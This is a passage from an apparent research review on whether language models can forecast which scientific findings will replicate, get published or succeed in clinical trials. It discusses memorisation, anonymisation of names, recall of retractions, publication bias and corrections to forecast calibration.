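The closest published test of whether a model remembers what later happened to a paper comes from finance. In *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?*, Lu, Luo and Yu (2026) had GPT-4o referee papers from 2024 finance meetings, then checked which appeared in the field's top three journals within two years. In the main sample of 276 papers, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with a 2.9 percentage point higher chance of publication in those journals, a 44% increase over the base rate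 of 6.5%.

All of these publications came after GPT-4o's cutoff, but information could have leaked earlier, for example through a CV that listed a paper as under revision. The team therefore asked GPT-4o for each paper's publication status. It answered that it didn't know for 96% of the papers when given only the title, and for 90% when also given the authors. It occasionally claimed that a paper had been published, but did so more often for papers that remained unpublished. Controlling for these claims hardly changed the relationship between scores and publication.

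Together with the cutoff, this makes recall of the outcome an unlikely explanation. Recall of commentary is harder to rule out because finance papers often circulate for years before publication, and GPT-4o's input included the authors' names. However, its scores for correctness and clarity predicted publication, while its scores for originality and significance did not. If GPT-4o were repeating what people had said about well-known working papers, its significance score would probably have predicted publication too. Only 18 of the papers reached a top journal, so these differences are uncertain. Publication also depends on editors' preferences, and the papers they prefer may not be the ones that replicate.

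The newer GPT-5 has a cutoff of September 2024, after some of the papers had been published. It named the correct journal for four of them. When Lu and colleagues excluded the two known to have been submitted or online before that cutoff, GPT-5's correctness score still predicted publication.

### Removing names

Hiding a paper's authorship from a model prevents it from directly using the author's reputation. *Epistemic Blinding* (Cuccarese, 2026) tested the effect of names on a different task, choosing drug targets. Claude received measurements for 100 genes and had to rank the best 20 using only those data. One version used the genes' real names, and the other replaced them with codes such as "Gene_088".

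When Claude was given gene names, it ranked the well-known cancer gene KRAS first for colorectal cancer and cited existing drugs as a reason, though the data did not mention them. When codes replaced the names, KRAS came fifth. Across four cancers, the named and coded lists shared 84% of their genes. Two runs of the same prompt would also differ somewhat, so the names may not account for all of the remaining 16%.

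Both versions found every approved drug target there was to find, an average of 2.75 per cancer, so this result doesn't show that names are useless for accuracy. The names could only have changed which unproven genes were listed.

Names seemed to matter more when the data were ambiguous. The two lists overlapped by 90% for a leukemia with a strong genetic signal and by 75% for a brain tumor with a weak one. If replication forecasts work similarly, an author's reputation would most influence forecasts for claims with middling statistics, where a forecaster most needs help. In another test, on about 500 large US companies, hiding the stock symbols changed around a third of Claude's top 20 investments.

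Removing a name doesn't always hide an identity. Cuccarese points out that a mutation rate of 42% in colorectal cancer effectively identifies KRAS. Abstracts can also identify their authors. In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (Gloire and Mitra, 2026), a model was given the title and abstract of a paper published after its training and picked the author from five researchers in the same area. It was right 42% of the time, while guessing would be right 20% of the time. People were right 11% of the time, which is worse than guessing and makes them a poor benchmark.

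A model forecasting a replication would not have a list of five candidates, so identifying the author would be harder. But it may not need to identify the author. It could lower its forecast just because the abstract resembles the work of a group that critics have singled out.

### Naming the experiment and changing its materials

Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, varied familiarity directly in 41,904 trials based on classic psychology experiments. Some prompts named the psychological effect being tested, while others presented the same task as routine. Bose also ran each experiment with both its textbook materials and invented ones with the same structure.

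One was Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which people have to say which line matches another after hearing several others give the same wrong answer. Human participants go along with the group about 37% of the time. The models read the scripted wrong answers of five other agents before giving their own. The table shows how often they went along:

| Model | Lines, unnamed | Lines, named | Invented symbols, named |
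|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 0% | 0.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 0.4% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0% | 83.3% | 39.2% |

The open-weight OpenAI model gpt-oss-120B conformed only when the prompt named the experiment. In some answers it stated the correct length before choosing the group's answer. Without the name, it failed to reproduce a result that was presumably in its training data. GPT-4o failed in the same way on the 1981 shopping problem.

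The experiment's name may have worked as an instruction, because the word "conformity" in "Asch conformity experiment" could cue a model to conform. Bose suggests testing this with a wrong label, such as calling the conformity task an anchoring study, but hasn't run that test yet.

Changing the materials can distinguish memory of a particular experiment from a more general tendency. When the prompt named the experiment and described the model as warm and fond of group harmony, Llama 3.3 70B conformed in 46.2% of trials with lines but only 3.8% with invented symbols, as would be expected if it had remembered the textbook experiment. With the same prompt, gpt-oss-120B conformed in 96.7% of trials with lines and 85.8% with symbols, so its behavior depended much less on the familiar materials. The Llama models made more mistakes on the symbol task even without a group, which complicates the comparison.

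The other effects, tested only on gpt-oss-120B, followed different patterns. In the framing experiment, people prefer a sure option more when the choice is described as gains rather than losses. The model showed almost no such difference when the prompt didn't name the effect. When the prompt named it, the difference was 62 percentage points with the textbook scenario and 79 with an invented one. If the model were repeating the textbook statistic, the effect should have been smaller with the invented scenario, but the model may have learned what framing experiments are supposed to show. Bose used only one scenario of each kind, so the larger effect with the invented scenario could also be particular to the scenarios chosen.

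The model never showed the sunk cost effect, the tendency to continue a failing project because of money already spent, whether or not the effect was named. The anchoring experiment tests whether an irrelevant number influences people's estimates. The number did not affect the model's estimates when the model could already answer the question correctly, but the estimates nearly matched the number when the quantity was invented. Naming the effect made little difference. A single test of whether a model has memorized psychology would therefore miss much of this variation.

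In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) made small changes to wording that greatly altered its meaning. The answers of language models, including Centaur, which was trained on psychology experiments, then differed notably from people's. This would happen if models responded partly to familiar wording, but it could also happen if they misunderstood the new meaning.

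All of these experiments measure how a model behaves as a participant. A model asked whether Asch's finding would replicate can use training data about Asch's work, even if its simulated participants never conform. Bose's results are therefore more relevant to simulations than to direct forecasts.

### Whether models remember criticism

The commentary route requires a model to have retained criticism and connected it to the right study. Retracted papers can test this because retractions are public and unambiguous. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) gave three open-weight models the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted papers that had attracted a lot of online attention. Journals had retracted all of them before October 2023, at least nine months before the models' cutoffs. The models could not search the web.

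GPT OSS 120B identified 29 of the retracted papers (18%), Gemma 3 identified 25 (16%) and DeepSeek R1 identified 19 (12%). For papers that had not been retracted, the models made 28 false claims of retraction and more than 48,000 correct denials. The models had therefore retained some information about a minority of the retractions. All three identified 14 of the same retracted papers, while fewer than one would be expected by chance.

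The models' memories were vague. Gemma attributed a journal's retraction of a well-known superconductivity paper to fabricated data, but the official notice cited problems with the origin of the materials, the measurements and the data processing. A model may remember that a paper caused a scandal without remembering why. That memory would be enough to lower a forecast, but it wouldn't help the model judge a similar paper that nobody had criticized.

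The models may have retained more about the retractions than the low recognition rates suggest. They often replied that the abstract contained no sign of a retraction, as if the task were to search the text rather than their memory. A model could also rate a criticized paper lower without being able to identify it as retracted, but an earlier study shows little sign of this. In *Does ChatGPT ignore article retractions and other reliability concerns?*, Thelwall, Lehtisaari and Katsirea (2025) had ChatGPT 4o-mini evaluate 217 retracted or questionable papers 30 times each. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned the retraction or the relevant errors, and 190 of the papers received fairly high scores.

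Models can also remember a study's findings without remembering that it was retracted. *AI misuse of retracted literature* asked three chatbots 93 questions based on retracted stem cell papers. ChatGPT based 74 of its answers on retracted papers, Grok 3 based 53, and DeepSeek one. ChatGPT was also the best at identifying the paper behind each question, so its high number partly reflects a better memory for the literature. In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, ChatGPT 5 did best of nine free tools, handling 8 of 15 retracted papers correctly.

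These results make it less likely that models released in 2024 and 2025 could forecast most failures just by remembering criticism of individual papers, though later models may remember more. Retraction is also an imperfect substitute for failed replication, because a retraction may lead to only one notice and a few news stories, while a famous failed replication can lead to years of argument, textbook revisions and inclusion in lists such as FORRT's *Reversals & Replications*, which collects findings that failed or reversed direction.

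Nobody seems to have published a direct test of whether models know which classic findings failed to replicate. Researchers could easily run one by taking failures from FORRT's list, adding equally famous findings that held up, and asking models without web access which were which. Even researchers who used models to forecast the results of famous replications have often not checked whether the models remembered those results. Saynova and colleagues, for example, did not check this for Many Labs 2 in their main analysis.

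There also seems to be no published test of whether models rate a failed finding lower when they recognize it. Researchers could describe a famous failure in its original form and again with new materials, as Bose did, keeping the sample size and p-value the same. If the forecast rose from 20% to 60% with the new materials, the low forecast must have depended on recognition. They would need to do the same with findings that replicated, because an unfamiliar description might move every forecast toward the middle.

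### Separating discounting from repetition

Disguising a study shows whether a model's forecast depends on recognizing the study, but not whether the model learned a general lesson from criticism in its training data. To test whether it did, researchers could train models with and without critical commentary and compare their forecasts on two sets of claims. The two sets would have similar p-values, sample sizes, designs and replication outcomes, but critics would have written a lot about one set and nothing about the other.

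As with the door and orange studies, a model that repeats criticism should lower its forecasts only for the criticized claims, while one that has learned to discount should also lower them for obscure claims with the same weaknesses. A third set of obscure claims with strong statistics would reveal whether a model had simply become pessimistic about everything. The table gives invented average forecasts from the models without and with criticism in their training:

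| What the model learned from criticism | Weak, criticized claims | Weak, obscure claims | Strong, obscure claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which studies have a bad reputation | 75% → 25% | 75% → 75% | 85% → 85% |
| To discount weak evidence | 75% → 40% | 75% → 40% | 85% → 80% |
| To doubt all published claims | 75% → 40% | 75% → 40% | 85% → 50% |
| Nothing, because it already discounted weak evidence | 40% → 40% | 40% → 40% | 80% → 80% |

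A real model would probably show a mixture of these patterns. SCORE could supply many of the obscure claims, since its individual outcomes became public only in 2026. The comparison wouldn't need many claims, because it measures changes in forecasts rather than their accuracy. If the difference between the two forecast changes in a matched pair has an SD of 20 percentage points across pairs, about 32 pairs would give an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 10 points.

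Some of the necessary models already exist. Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DatedGPT*, trained 12 models of the same size on text up to each year from 2013 to 2024, and used them to rate news headlines as good or bad for a company's stock. For each headline, they separated the newest model's rating into the rating from a model with no later text and the difference between the two. A replication version would fit this equation:

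outcome = *a* + *b*₁ × early forecast + *b*₂ × (later forecast − early forecast)

If *b*₂ is above zero, the later text adds useful information. In the stock data, a one-SD increase in the early rating went with a next-day return 0.28 percentage points higher, and a one-SD increase in the difference added another 0.26 points. The second figure measures how much of a model's apparent foresight can come from text written after the event.

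Later text contains replication outcomes, criticism of particular studies and general lessons about weak evidence, so this equation alone can't separate discounting from repetition. The obscure claims are therefore necessary. Nobody appears to have published the full comparison for replication forecasts.

One obstacle is that the dated models are weak. The DatedGPT models with 1.3 billion parameters scored 23% to 24% on a broad multiple-choice academic test where guessing gives 25%. If such a model failed to discount weak claims, it may be because it hardly understood them. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) describes the accuracy of its own dated models as a conservative lower bound for this kind of forecasting.

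*SciTBERT* (Gebhart and Funk, 2026) offers a more specialized alternative, a set of 13 small models trained on scientific papers, patents and educational web pages, with cutoffs from 2013 to 2025. Each model turns a document into a list of numbers that could serve as input to a replication predictor like those described earlier. Researchers could train the same predictor on the same past outcomes with each year's model and see whether later text changed its forecasts. But educational web pages probably leave out many of the blog posts and arguments that make up critical commentary, so even the later models may have been trained on little of it.

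Ending a model's training text in 2013 removes later criticism, but it also removes every other fact and method from the following years. The model in *NoLBERT* (2025) was trained only on text from 1976 to 1995, which largely excludes discussion of the replication crisis, but it could hardly judge a study of smartphone use. Researchers could instead train two models on text up to the same date and remove critical commentary from one model's training text. That would be expensive for a large model, and a filter would miss some of the criticism.

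Critics also don't choose their targets at random. They may notice a poor measure or an implausible theory, which the p-value and sample size don't reflect, so a criticized claim may be weaker than an uncriticized one with the same statistics. Researchers could avoid this problem by randomly choosing half of a set of obscure claims and training an existing model further on criticism of that half. If the model's forecasts of replication fell only for those claims, it would have learned their reputations. If the forecasts also fell for equally weak claims in the other half, the model would have learned something it could apply to studies that nobody has criticized.

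## Whether forecasts correct for missing null results

Training a model on randomly chosen criticism would show what leads it to discount findings, but not whether it discounts them by the right amount. Researchers can check the amount by comparing the model's forecasts with results that were not selected for statistical significance.

### What a correct discount looks like

A model that corrects for missing null results should forecast smaller effects than papers report. The reduction should be largest for small studies, p-values near .05 and surprising claims. On average, the model's forecasts should match results from studies that were not selected by outcome.

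Suppose that half of the treatments researchers test in a field do nothing, and that the effects of the other half vary around zero with an SD of 0.3. Half is a reasonable guess for psychology, because if registered reports have 80% power, their 44% rate of positive results implies that about 52% of the hypotheses are true.

Now a study with 50 people per group reports an effect of 0.50 SD, with a standard error of 0.20 SD. An estimate this large is about 4.8 times as likely if the treatment works as if it does nothing, so the chance that it works rises from 50% to 83%. Even if it works, luck probably contributed to the estimate, and the best guess is the published effect multiplied by

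0.3² / (0.3² + 0.2²) = 0.69

The corrected effect is 0.83 × 0.69 × 0.50 SD, or about 0.29 SD. The same calculation gives these results for other studies:

| Published effect | People per group | p-value | Share of tested treatments that work | Corrected effect | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 SD | 500 | Below .001 | 50% | 0.48 SD | 4% |
| 0.80 SD | 50 | Below .001 | 50% | 0.55 SD | 31% |
| 0.50 SD | 50 | .012 | 50% | 0.29 SD | 43% |
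| 0.40 SD | 50 | .046 | 50% | 0.19 SD | 52% |
| 0.50 SD | 50 | .012 | 10% | 0.12 SD | 76% |

The last row represents a surprising claim from a line of research where few ideas work. Selective analysis would justify larger reductions in every row.

Like Ioannidis's formula, this calculation does not include the chance that a journal rejects a null result. Publication bias distorts forecasts by hiding how many treatments work and how large their effects usually are. If a forecaster saw only the significant results of studies with 50 people per group and assumed there were no others, they would conclude that every treatment works and that effects vary with an SD of about 0.54. They would then reduce an observed effect of 0.50 SD only to 0.44 SD. A model can therefore account correctly for chance variation and still forecast too high.

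### Health surveys and clinical trials

Health surveys are a good source of unselected results, because researchers can compute every correlation in them, interesting or not. In *Comparing Observational Exposure-Phenotype Correlations With Large Language Model Predictions*, Patel, Manrai, Ioannidis and colleagues computed 115,056 correlations between exposures, such as chemicals and diet, and bodily traits in 80,000 US adults.

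The language model saw only 1,500 of these pairs. A third had correlations that were significant after a strict correction for the number of tests, a third were significant only after a looser one, and a third were not significant. The model had to predict each correlation's sign, size and p-value. The abstract identifies the model as GPT-4o in one place and as o1, also a 2024 OpenAI model, in another.

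The predicted sign matched the data for 65% of the pairs that passed the strict correction, 43% of those that passed only the looser one, and 12% of the pairs that the abstract calls borderline. This last group is probably the nonsignificant pairs rather than the 1,233 pairs for which the model rated the evidence as borderline, because the other figures imply that the predicted sign matched the data for at least 22% of those 1,233.

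Guessing between positive and negative would match about 50% of the time, so the scoring must have allowed "no correlation" as an answer. The 12% is hard to interpret without knowing how Patel and colleagues scored the nonsignificant pairs. If they counted these pairs as having no correlation, the model wrongly predicted a correlation for 88% of them, as someone who had read mostly positive results might. If they used the signs of the tiny measured correlations, the model probably answered "no correlation" for most pairs, which would be sensible.

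The predicted and measured sizes of the associations had a weak rank correlation of 0.21. Multiplying every prediction by ten would not change that figure. The study shows that the model predicted strong associations better than weak ones, but not whether it lowered its predictions to account for missing null results.

Clinical trial registries also contain many failures. In *DeepImagine*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that 50.45% of 14,451 mid-stage and late-stage drug trials with posted results had missed their primary objectives. A model that predicted success as often as published papers report it would greatly overestimate how many of these trials succeeded.

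Early chat models seemed to predict success for nearly every clinical trial. In *Can artificial intelligence predict clinical trial outcomes?*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-3.5 identified 99.8% of the successful trials but only 0.8% of the failures. GPT-4 identified every success and 5.9% of the failures, but it was tested on only about 40 trials. HINT, a specialized program that is not a language model, identified 47.3% of the failures but missed many successes.

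However, labeling each forecast a success or failure exaggerates this kind of bias. A model that gave every trial a 55% chance of success would label them all successes, even though its average forecast would be only a few points too high.

Newer models do better. *CT Open* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used repeated web searches to find trials with no public results before a cutoff date, then scored forecasts against the results that appeared later. A manual check of 50 of the trials found possible earlier results for only one, in a blurry photograph of a conference poster.

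They report balanced accuracy, which averages the share of successes and the share of failures that a forecaster identifies, so calling every trial a success scores 50%. On trials with results after August 2025, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 both scored 74% on whether one treatment would significantly beat another. A model that recognized every success would still need to recognize 48% of the failures to reach that score, so neither model shared GPT-3.5's tendency to predict success almost every time. Both scored only 58% on whether a trial would meet its endpoint, which a model could reach by recognizing every success and just 16% of the failures. A simple neural network that used facts such as the trial's phase and enrollment scored 68% on both kinds of question.

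These trials are much less selected than journal articles, but Wang and colleagues could score only those that eventually reported results, so trials that never report are still missing.

### The argument that models inherit the bias

Lee proposed testing models on clinical trials but did not run the test. Lee expects the models' forecasts to be optimistic because experienced scientists know about unpublished failures from their own work and from colleagues, while a language model has mostly the published record.

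As in the Predicting Replicability Challenge, high forecasts for the trials that failed would not prove bias, because even a well-calibrated forecaster can't tell exactly which trials will fail. A better test would compare the average forecast for all trials with the share that succeed.

A more promising proposal of Lee's is to measure how skewed the published results are in several medical fields, then check whether models are more optimistic about the more skewed fields. This would test the argument's assumption that the literature and the forecasts are linked. Lee also suggests giving models related trials that succeeded, related trials that failed, or both, and expects that giving them only the successes would make the forecasts worse.

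Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, puts a number on the skew, called the null result gap:

gap = share of published hypotheses presented as successful − share that are true or replicate

Chauhan estimates a gap of 0.56 for psychology by subtracting 0.36, the replication rate from a 2015 project that repeated 100 psychology studies, from an assumed 0.92. Using SCORE's replication rate of 49.3% of papers instead would reduce the gap to 0.43. Both calculations assume that every failed replication means the hypothesis was false. Chauhan's estimates for drug discovery (0.60) and cancer biology (0.35) are also rough.

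Chauhan argues that automated research systems could widen the gap. One example is ego depletion, the idea that using self-control leaves people with less of it. A system that searched only the older literature would miss the large 2016 replication that gave the idea little support. It would find many supportive studies and could propose new treatments based on them. Even a model that discounts claims well from memory could misjudge them if its search results are this one-sided.

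Chauhan represents such problems by multiplying the gap by 1.4 for searching the literature, 1.3 for writing it up and 1.2 for automated review, for a combined factor of 2.18. Chauhan based these numbers on findings from related research, but nobody measured them in a working system. They give psychology an index of 1.22, which can't be a difference between two shares because it is greater than 1, and Chauhan says it shouldn't be read as a probability.

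Researchers have measured the skew of the literature and the errors of particular models. The claim that the skew causes the errors is an inference. Chauhan describes the gap as a property of publishing, not of language models, so the 0.56 is how wrong a model would be if it took psychology papers at face value. This figure is unrelated to the 0.56 scaling factor for GPT-4's simulations.

### Models that are too pessimistic

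In the biology test from *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, described earlier, leading models underestimated how often hypotheses were true. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 ranked the hypotheses fairly well, with AUCs of 0.74 and 0.75, but gave probabilities that were too low on average. If models simply inherited the literature's optimism, their probabilities should be too high.

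This doesn't prove that the models had corrected for publication bias. The researchers chose the hypotheses so that exactly half were true, unlike in the original data. If only one in ten such hypotheses is normally true, evidence that favours a hypothesis by 4 to 1 should raise its probability to 31%. In a test where half are true, the same evidence should raise it to 80%. Forecasts correctly based on the usual rate would therefore look too pessimistic in this test.

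Every model without extra training also changed its forecast too much after each result it read. If a forecaster weighs evidence correctly, a change in its forecast should match the change in how often such hypotheses turn out to be true. The worst model, a small open-weight Qwen model that answered without reasoning first, made changes about eight times too large. A model can therefore start by giving a hypothesis a low probability and still give each supporting result too much weight instead of discounting it.

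### Other reasons for inflated forecasts

Learning from published results also doesn't easily explain why simulated effects are often larger than published ones. In Cui, Li and Zhou's *Can AI replace human subjects?*, only 19.44% of the confidence intervals from GPT-4's simulations contained the original effect, and most of the simulated effects lay beyond the original studies' 95% intervals. Published effects already tend to be too large, but a model that had merely absorbed them would produce effects of the same size.

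Simulated people who vary too little could produce this excess by inflating standardized effects. When Saynova and colleagues raised the temperature to make the answers more varied, the effects shrank in most studies.

Low variety is a poor explanation for why GPT-4 overestimated the effects in the 70 survey experiments, though, because its predictions were too large even in percentage points, which don't depend on the spread. One guess is that the simulated participants paid too much attention. If half of real participants ignore a message while every simulated participant takes it in, the simulated effect will be twice the real one.

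Developers' further training of chat models could also affect their probabilities. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, asked 16 models about 60 everyday situations, such as an exam. They asked separately for the probability of success and the probability of failure, then calculated a score equivalent to

score = P(success) + P(failure) − 100

The researchers interpret a positive score as optimism. Fourteen models had positive scores, from 4.2 to 16.6 points, and only Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had negative ones.

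This interpretation is doubtful. A model that gives success 90% and failure 10% in every situation is very optimistic but scores zero, while one that gives success 70% and failure 15%, an example from the paper's abstract, scores −15 and would count as pessimistic. A positive score mostly shows that a model gives high probabilities to whatever outcome the question mentions. Cho and Koshiyama also define separate scores for success and failure, which would help, but their main comparisons use the sum.

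In their comparison of base models with the chat versions made from them, chat training lowered the score in all five Qwen pairs, by 6 to 16 points, and raised it in all four Llama pairs, by 15 to 41 points. The exact sizes are uncertain because some base models often failed to give a usable answer. But the two versions in each pair had the same initial training, so later training can evidently move a model's stated probabilities by more than ten points in either direction without changing what the model first learned from journals. If the same is true of questions about research, a forecast that is too high is weak evidence that the literature misled the model.

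Comparing simulations with direct forecasts also suggests that publication bias was not the main cause of GPT-4's inflation. GPT-4's simulated effects were almost twice as large as the real ones (the 0.56 factor), whereas the direct forecasts of recent models in Vivalt's study were only slightly too spread out (slopes of 0.86 to 0.90). A registered plan contains no published estimate of the effect, so a forecast based on one depends largely on the model's estimate of how big effects usually are. Publication bias distorts that estimate, so if it were the main cause, the direct forecasts should have been inflated too.

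This suggests that simulating people causes much of the inflation, but the two studies also used different models and different kinds of experiment. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did not overestimate effects on intentions when it simulated participants, so newer models may be better at both tasks. Researchers could settle this by having one model forecast the same experiments with and without simulating participants.

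### Correcting the forecasts

The simplest correction is an instruction in the prompt, but it doesn't work very well. Telling models in the biology test to start from a probability of 50% improved their calibration modestly but made them worse at ranking the hypotheses. When Cho and Koshiyama warned GPT-5.4 that AI systems are often too optimistic, its average estimate fell by only 3.6 points. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that leading models overrated weak proposals for machine-learning research, and that stricter prompts mostly replaced wrong acceptances with wrong rejections.

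Rescaling uses cases with known outcomes to fit a formula that adjusts a model's forecasts to better match those outcomes. In the biology test, this made the original models almost as well calibrated as those with extra training, but rescaling can't improve how a model ranks cases from least to most likely.

Training on outcomes can improve both. In the biology test, the best model trained this way had a Brier score of 0.177, compared with about 0.25 for the leading models without such training, and an AUC of 0.82. For neuroscience drugs, *Statistical NLP for Optimization of Clinical Trial Success Prediction in Pharmaceutical R&D* (2025) reports that a language model trained on trial outcomes had 40% less squared error than the benchmark success rates that drug companies normally use. OpenAI and the biotech startup Babylon Biosciences have also been adapting models to spot drugs that will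 miss their main goal in a trial, according to Fierce Biotech's *With fine-tuned AI models, OpenAI, Babylon aim to predict clinical trial successes*.

But training on outcomes alone may not be enough. Zheng and colleagues trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 127,000 past trial results to predict a trial's result directly from its design. Its best macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for successes and failures, was 57 out of 100, compared with 39 for predicting success every time.

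GPT-5 did much better with a different method, in which the model starts from the known result of a similar past trial and changes one feature at a time, such as the drug or the entry requirements, estimating the new result at each step. Using seven past trials as starting points raised its macro-F1 from 69 to 81 without extra training. Seven attempts from the same past trial raised it only to 76, so some of the gain came from the variety of past results. Past trials include failures, which makes them a much better guide to a new trial than journal abstracts would be.

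### A corrected belief or a learned base rate

A model can improve its average forecast without learning to tell weak evidence from strong. Suppose it learns to halve every published effect. In the table of corrected effects, three studies report 0.50 SD, so the model would forecast 0.25 SD for each. The correct forecasts are 0.48, 0.29 and 0.12 SD. Halving might be right on average, but the forecast would be too low for the large study and too high for the surprising claim.

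A learned base rate also fails when the rate changes, as it may have for the teams in the Predicting Replicability Challenge that anchored on earlier replication rates. The model in the biology test could fail in the same way. When it was trained on two areas of biology and tested on a third, its probabilities stayed about right overall, but it lost much of its ability to tell true hypotheses from false ones. Half of the hypotheses in every area were true, so the model may have learned little more than to centre its forecasts on 50%. Testing it on an area where only a fifth are true would show how much its calibration depended on the 50% rate.

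Base rates can't explain everything that training changed. The researchers also compared hypotheses that had similar forecasts before the model saw a result, and measured how well the size of its reaction to each result matched the outcomes. On this measure, 1 is correct and lower values mean overreaction. Training raised the small Qwen model from 0.13 to 0.89, so it had learned roughly how much to change its forecasts after a result in the areas it trained on. But the version with the most accurate forecasts overall, by Brier score, reached only 0.41, which means it still reacted to individual results more than twice as strongly as it should have.
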